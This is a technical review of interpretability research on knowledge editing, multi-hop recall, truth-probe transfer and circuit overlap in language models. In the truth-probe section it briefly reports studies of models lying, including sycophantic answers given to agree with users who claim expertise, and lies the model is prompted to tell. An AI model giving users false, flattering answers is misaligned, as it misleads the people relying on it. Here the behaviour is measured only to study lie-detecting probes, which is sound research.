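Here k is the activation that the layer receives for the subject in the original prompt, scaled to length one, and u is the change that produces the new answer. For any other input h, the edit adds (k · h)u to the output. It therefore has its full effect on the original prompt and affects other prompts only as far as their activations resemble k. The same kind of overlap mixes up people with similar names in Wang and Sun's analysis. A nickname or translation made of other tokens may produce a quite different h, in which case the edit will do little.

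### Paraphrases and other languages

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 facts in Chinese for *CLM-Bench* and matched them with English versions. For one fact, they changed the main economic form of medieval Europe from the manorial economy to industrial manufacturing. They made 1,000 such edits at once in Llama 3 8B, then asked for each fact in the wording used for the edit, in different wording and in the other language. The table shows the share of the new answers' tokens that the model got right after editing with two methods, MEMIT and PMET.

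| Edits | Chinese, same words | Chinese, reworded | English, same words | English, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT in Chinese | 63.2% | 56.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| MEMIT in English | 44.4% | 44.9% | 75.5% | 39.1% |
| MEMIT in both | 63.2% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 38.9% |
| PMET in Chinese | 41.8% | 41.5% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| PMET in English | 43.2% | 43.1% | 19.6% | 19.0% |

MEMIT's edits probably had almost no effect in the other language, even though English edits scored 44.4 per cent in Chinese. PMET scored about 43 per cent in Chinese and 19 per cent in English whichever language the edits were in, which suggests that it hardly changed the answers at all. Those figures are therefore probably what the model scores with no edit, since it gets credit for matching part of an answer.

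MEMIT's English edits gained about 56 points in the original wording and 20 in paraphrases, so a little over a third of the effect carried over. For Chinese edits, about two thirds carried over.

Hu and colleagues also found that the weight changes for Chinese and English were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.042. Editing in both languages produced a weight change almost exactly equal to the sum of the two. They infer that the model keeps its knowledge in separate subspaces for each language, which challenges the idea of a shared code.

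This seems too strong, given that Körner and colleagues could move the meaning of a noun from one set of languages into another. The angle between two edits measures what the editing method did, and the method started from different tokens and targeted different answers. Under the formula above, two edits whose k vectors barely overlap will be nearly at right angles and can be added with little interference, regardless of where the model stored the original fact. A model could map both names for medieval Europe to one concept at a later layer and still produce this result. Editing higher layers didn't help, which counts somewhat against that explanation, though the activations there may still have differed by language.

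### What a failed edit leaves open

When an edit doesn't spread to paraphrases, the network may store several copies of the fact, of which the edit changed only one, or the edit may have changed none of them. Adding (k · h)u to the output can outweigh the old answer without changing whatever produced it. In that case, testing paraphrases measures how widely the added term takes effect and gives little evidence about how many copies of the fact there are.

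Removing a fact is a better test than overwriting it, if researchers can find it. One proposal is that each fact depends on a small set of *knowledge neurons* in the MLP blocks. These neurons are language-independent if the same ones support the fact in every language, and degenerate (a term from biology) if different sets can each supply the fact alone. A fact with degenerate neurons would survive the removal of any one set, but the sets would be spare copies rather than fragments unless each worked only for certain questions.

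The evidence suggests that languages share some of the neurons used for a fact, as von Rad and colleagues found when they removed the neurons that mattered most for it. Hu and colleagues describe the neurons that their Chinese and English edits changed as largely separate, yet about half of the most-changed neurons in the layer they analysed were the same. Because they pooled many edits, the shared neurons could be ones that any edit would change, so the overlap is weak evidence about a single fact.

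Both approaches depend on locating the fact first, and the disagreement between Choe and colleagues' tests suggests that this step can go wrong. A method that ranks neurons by their effect on one prompt will always rank some neurons highest, whether or not they hold the fact.

### Using a fact as a step towards another

Two-step questions test whether a model can use a stored fact when the prompt doesn't name the fact's subject. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which also traces opposites and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that when the model processed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin".

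To check that the middle step mattered, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". The second step can therefore use a state representation from a different prompt, as we would expect if capitals were in a shared store. Latents for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly. These examples are also selected successes, since the tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

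They also found a second path from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas, and so did not depend on the stored fact about the state's capital. If someone edited that fact to make Houston the capital, this shortcut would still favour Austin. Such shortcuts could explain why models do so badly on two-step questions after an edit, even when the edit has changed the underlying fact.

Shortcuts also make success hard to interpret, because a model may have seen the first and last items together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues drop questions where that might have happened. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts instead. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document,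 that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also trained the models on hundreds of worked examples about other people. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born.

The models mostly answered correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they had learned both facts. One possible reason is that the model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, so by the time it retrieves Hay's name, it has already passed the layer that stores her birthplace. But that should cause failures on only about half of the questions, and forcing a Llama model to store the facts in the right order didn't help.

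Balesni and colleagues suspect that the form "Hay" takes when a model produces it as an answer doesn't work as input for another lookup. Wang and Sun blame the same split between subject and answer for the reversal curse. Writing the name down would fix this, because the model would then read "Hay" as a subject.

The split can't be complete. When the models learned both facts from one document, or found both in the prompt, they answered some of the questions, though learning from one document may just create a shortcut from Russ to Showing. There is stronger evidence from a Llama model that could combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts it was right about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent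 when asked for the real fact directly. Balesni and colleagues have no explanation for why one real fact makes this difference. Perhaps pretraining presents a well-known entity so often, both as a subject and as an answer, that the model learns to connect the two.

Newer models are much better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and requires an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports another large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Few texts are likely to have linked Tesla's death to radon, so these models probably don't rely only on shortcuts and can use at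 least some stored facts as intermediate steps. Researchers could test whether the models use the same entry that answers the direct question by editing a model's stored age for Tesla's death and checking whether the element changes too.

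## Carrying probes and circuits from one context to another

An edit to a stored fact is evidence of a shared representation only if it also works on questions that were not used to make the edit. The same reasoning applies to probes, steering directions (vectors added to the activations) and circuits. Researchers fit one of these in context A, apply it unchanged in context B, and compare it with one fitted in B. Copying activations between languages follows the same design. Transferring a probe or steering direction tests whether two contexts share directions, while transferring a circuit tests whether they share mechanisms.

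### What to compare a transfer score with

Whether a probe's accuracy in a new context is good depends on how well a simple baseline and a probe trained in that context perform. Suppose a probe learns to recognise lists of three objects from texts about bricks, and then classifies 70 per cent of texts about apples correctly. That would be an excellent result if guessing gave 50 per cent and a probe trained on apples reached only 72 per cent, but a poor one if counting commas gave 68 per cent and a probe trained on apples reached 99 per cent.

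Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts such scores on a common scale:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score simple features of the text can reach without the model, and the ceiling is the best score available. The brick probe gets 0.91 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. For published probes of language models, Garg mostly sets the ceiling at a perfect score. A probe fitted in B gives a more useful ceiling for questions about sharing, because no probe from A can detect what the model doesn't represent in B.

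A baseline can change how a probe's accuracy should be interpreted. Early linear probes of OthelloGPT labelled squares as black, white or empty with 74 per cent accuracy. Garg shows that labelling each disc by who placed it, and ignoring every later flip, is enough to reach 80 per cent. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that was trained on a small model's lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, the lies about every subject followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

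Tests of circuits also need a random baseline, because removing any large set of parts damages a model. Researchers have to test transfer in both directions, since a circuit for a demanding task may work on an easier one even if the easier task's circuit fails on the demanding one.

### One direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of a statement along a single direction, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others. Garg could predict whether statements comparing two numbers were true from their wording alone, with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so a probe's success when trained and tested on such statements is weak evidence that the model represents truth. The transfer results are stronger evidence. Predictions based on wording patterns learned from the number statements were no better than guessing on statements about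 Spanish translations, at 49 per cent accuracy, while the published probes reached 97 per cent.

Negation caused trouble early on. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements lost roughly 20 per cent of their accuracy on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions, and a little algebra shows how the explanation works. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

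τg + τp q,

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. Among plain statements, true and false ones differ by 2(g + q), so a probe trained on them points along g + q. Among negated statements, they differ by 2(g − q). If g and q are at right angles, the probe's success on negated statements depends on

(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖².

The probe works if g is longer than q, performs at chance if they are equally long, and reverses the labels if q is longer. Training on both kinds of statement cancels q and leaves a probe along g, which works on both kinds.

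Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three situations at different depths of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, q explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and g about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent. By the middle of the network, g dominated. As the algebra predicts, probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 labelled negated statements the wrong way round, while those trained in the middle layers worked on negated statements too.

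For these statements about cities, the product τp is positive when the city and the country match. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true because they don't match. The early layers may therefore register whether the two match, and later layers may account for the "not". If so, the reversed scores come from an intermediate step in one calculation and are not evidence that the model has a second concept of truth for negated statements.

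### Truth in different tasks

Poulis and colleagues score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Arithmetic and geography have little wording in common, so this is good evidence of a shared direction.

Probes transferred poorly when a statement required counting. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims themselves scored 0.82. The model represented the truth of the longer claims fairly well, but largely along a different direction. The longer claims also had more words, which may account for part of the drop. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on those sums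 scored only 0.59 under one of the prompts, so a failure to transfer there would mean little. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the original one.

Other probes predict whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained such probes on seven sets of questions. Probes transferred well between sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the researchers describe as nearly orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

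Training on six of the sets still gave much worse results on the seventh than training on the seventh itself. Training on all seven at once worked almost as well as training a separate probe for each, which might suggest that there is a common direction after all. But Azizian and colleagues got about the same performance by simply adding the seven separate probes together. If directions d₁ and d₂ are at right angles, then

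d₁ · (d₁ + d₂) = ‖d₁‖²,

so the sum picks up d₁ as strongly as d₁ does by itself. A probe that works in every context can therefore be a bundle of separate directions, and only transfer to a context absent from its training tests whether it is more than that.

The same ambiguity affects the largest recent test. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.3 70B with statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in an ethical sense. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. They mostly failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would score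 close to 0 here, so a score near 0.5 suggests that the instruction disturbed the direction itself.

A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that failed transfer between two contexts doesn't rule out a general direction. The second point is logically correct, but success after joint training doesn't establish a general direction either, for the reason just given. After removing the general directions, they found others that identified truth in one kind of statement but performed close to chance on the rest. These might be specific representations of truth, or they might reflect quirks of wording, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements.

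Ying and colleagues also show that ordinary cosine similarity makes directions look more separate than they are. Their activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied noticeably in fewer than 100, and the rest add noise to the comparison. A cosine that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary in it explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. The small cosines that Azizian and colleagues measured are therefore weaker evidence of separate directions than the failure of their probes to transfer.

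Further training can reduce how much a representation is shared between contexts. Before the 70B model was trained as a chat assistant, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on lies told to please the user, compared with 0.62 afterward.

Steering comes closest to testing the criterion of correct change, and the general truth direction did badly at it. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to wrong ones. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased this preference by 0.05 on average, on a logarithmic scale, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test used factual questions, which favour directions fitted to facts. Still, a probe can read the general direction, but adding it didn't improve answers, so it is poor evidence that the model uses a single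 variable for truth.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether truth probes transfer across logical changes to statements and to question answering. According to Poulis and colleagues, the probes transferred strongly across the logical changes and less well to question answering, which fits the other results.

### Circuits for variants of one task

A transferred circuit is evidence about mechanisms. Researchers keep the circuit, disable the rest of the model, and measure how much of the original behaviour survives. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* defines this *faithfulness* as

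(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else disabled, and ∅ is the model with every part disabled. If these preferences are 5, 4 and 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4. The formula has the same shape as Garg's scale.

The study covers four tasks: naming the person who receives something, recalling which object is in a box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. Its 32 variants change a task's wording, complexity or subject without changing what counts as the right answer. For each pair of variants, the researchers found one circuit per variant and tested both circuits on both variants. They counted a transfer as failed only if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts would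 explain. The table adds up the results for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The box task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, and many of its variants differ only in which item the model has to recall. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually as the positions got further apart, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate mechanism for every position, but it doesn't use one mechanism equally for all of them either.

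Transfer in only one direction often has a simple explanation. In Llama, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, while a circuit found on sums of two worked only on sums of two. The longer sums need extra steps, and a model that adds those steps to a common method is not fragmented. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. In all nine pairs for repeated sequences, both circuits transferred, which agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that differently wired circuits for copying are interchangeable.

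Researchers often compare circuits by their overlap instead, because this requires no further experiments on the model. *Edge overlap*, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Two circuits that each contained a random 5 per cent of a model's connections would have an overlap of about 0.03.

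Overlap was a poor proxy for transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Even in the last group, two circuits of equal size would typically share about 62 per cent of their connections.

A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and one found on the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 28 per cent were in both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent were only in the box circuit. As with the truth probe trained on everything, searching all contexts together finds something that works in all of them, whether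 or not the model uses the same mechanism in each.

One proposal is to group examples by the connections that matter for each example, then find a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the two variants. In the other pairs, it didn't consistently do better than random grouping.

### Why overlap doesn't prove a shared algorithm

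Merullo and colleagues found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 per cent of their attention heads, and interpreted this as a sign of a common algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests that kind of inference by including tasks with little in common, such as addition and school science questions. It covers six tasks and five models.

The study measures the consistency and specificity of circuits. A circuit is *consistent* if the same parts matter for most examples of the task, and *specific* if removing it damages its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. The researchers found circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and circuits made of single MLP neurons. The table gives the results for one of their two search methods.

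| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Removing the component circuit for science questions therefore hurt addition about as much as removing the one for addition did. For most tasks, removing the science circuit still did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type, but its parts mattered for almost everything. One attention head that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B sends nearly eight times as much attention to the marker at the beginning of the text as to the body of the prompt. A head like that adds to the overlap between any two tasks but doesn't help explain how the model does either.

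A lack of overlap can mislead too, because even the circuits for different examples of one task share few neurons. If two additions can depend on largely different neurons, as they might in a model that adds with many narrow rules, a lack of shared neurons between two tasks is weak evidence that their methods differ. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the models studied, circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents behaved much like circuits made of neurons.

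Changing the search method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. Component circuits found by the two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one method for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from studies that used different methods could easily mistake the effect of the method for evidence of separate mechanisms.

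Addition was the only task to show specificity. When the components found in its circuit but not in another task's were removed, the model lost 95 per cent of its accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. In this case, the unshared components are more informative than the shared ones.

### A common core with variations

Some mechanisms are partly shared across contexts. A model is more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo" if the prompt begins with "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." Earlier work had found attention heads responsible for this tendency to reuse words from the prompt, and described them as largely specific to each relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* tests that description on 19 relations in four families.

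For each relation, the researchers searched Llama 3.1 8B for the 80 attention heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They measured success as the share of the lost preference that was recovered. If the misleading sentence cuts the preference for "Beijing" over "Tokyo" from 4 to 1, and removing the heads raises it to 2.5, the recovery is 0.5.

Heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in its family and least well on other families. Compared with the average result for the same target, recovery was 0.51 higher on the same relation and 0.07 higher within the family, but 0.05 lower across families. The researchers then compared several ways of choosing the heads:

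| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Found on the target relation | 1.40 |
| Found on a mixture of the target's family | 1.31 |
| Family's heads, leaving out those found on all relations | 0.96 |
| Heads that separate searches rarely found | 0.08 |

The mixed search could succeed by combining several mechanisms, so its success alone doesn't show that the relations share one. The searches on single relations are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. On average, each found about 33 of the 80 heads from the mixed search, when chance would give about six (80 × 80 / 1,024, where 1,024 is the number of heads in the model). The heads that these separate searches found most often gave a recovery of 1.35 by themselves, while random sets of heads had almost no effect or a harmful one.

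The model therefore seems to use a common core of heads, plus others that vary with the family and the relation. The main experiments gave broadly the same results on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. But a recovery above 1 means that removing the heads did more than undo the effect of the misleading sentence, so they must also have been doing something else. Removal also shows only that many relations depend on the same heads, which might do somewhat different things for each relation.

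### The same construct in two programming languages

Programming languages allow a similar comparison, with the advantage that their grammar fixes the list of concepts in advance. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared the circuits for Python and Rust constructs in two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 that only contained its keyword, for instance in a comment. Wilam defined the construct's circuit as the neurons that were active on all of the first 50 prompts but not on all of the second 50.

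Wilam matched seven constructs between Python and Rust and measured how many neurons each pair of circuits shared, as a percentage of the smaller circuit. The loop circuits shared 53 per cent in DeepSeek and 34 per cent in Qwen. The circuits for function definitions, which begin with "def" in Python and "fn" in Rust, shared 15 per cent in DeepSeek and 4 per cent in Qwen. All seven pairs passed a threshold of 10 per cent in DeepSeek, and six did in Qwen.

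A fixed threshold doesn't account for overlap expected by chance. If a construct's neurons in one language made up 30 per cent of a layer, a random set from the other language would on average share 30 per cent with them. Shared spelling may also contribute to the overlap. "For", "if" and "return" are the same words in both languages, while function definitions and imports, the two pairs that shared the fewest neurons in both models, use different keywords. The comparison with prompts that merely contain the keyword should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

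The ranking of constructs by number of dedicated neurons was fairly similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the signal for a construct was clearest at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, whichever language the code was in.

Whether the two models have the same circuits depends on what "same" means. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five senses. Two circuits may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar time in training, connect to other parts in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations. Even in simple cases, circuits can match in one sense but not another. In Pythia models trained from different random starting weights, Trott found that heads attending to the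 previous token emerged at about the same time, after roughly two billion tokens, but where they appeared was less consistent.

Two circuits in the same model can do the same job without sharing a neuron, as separate circuits for counting bricks and counting apples would. Wilam tested the effect of removing neurons only for Python in Qwen, where it clearly and selectively impaired four of the seven constructs reported. Removing the Python neurons for "while" and then asking the model to complete a loop in Rust would show whether the overlap between the two languages' neurons matters.
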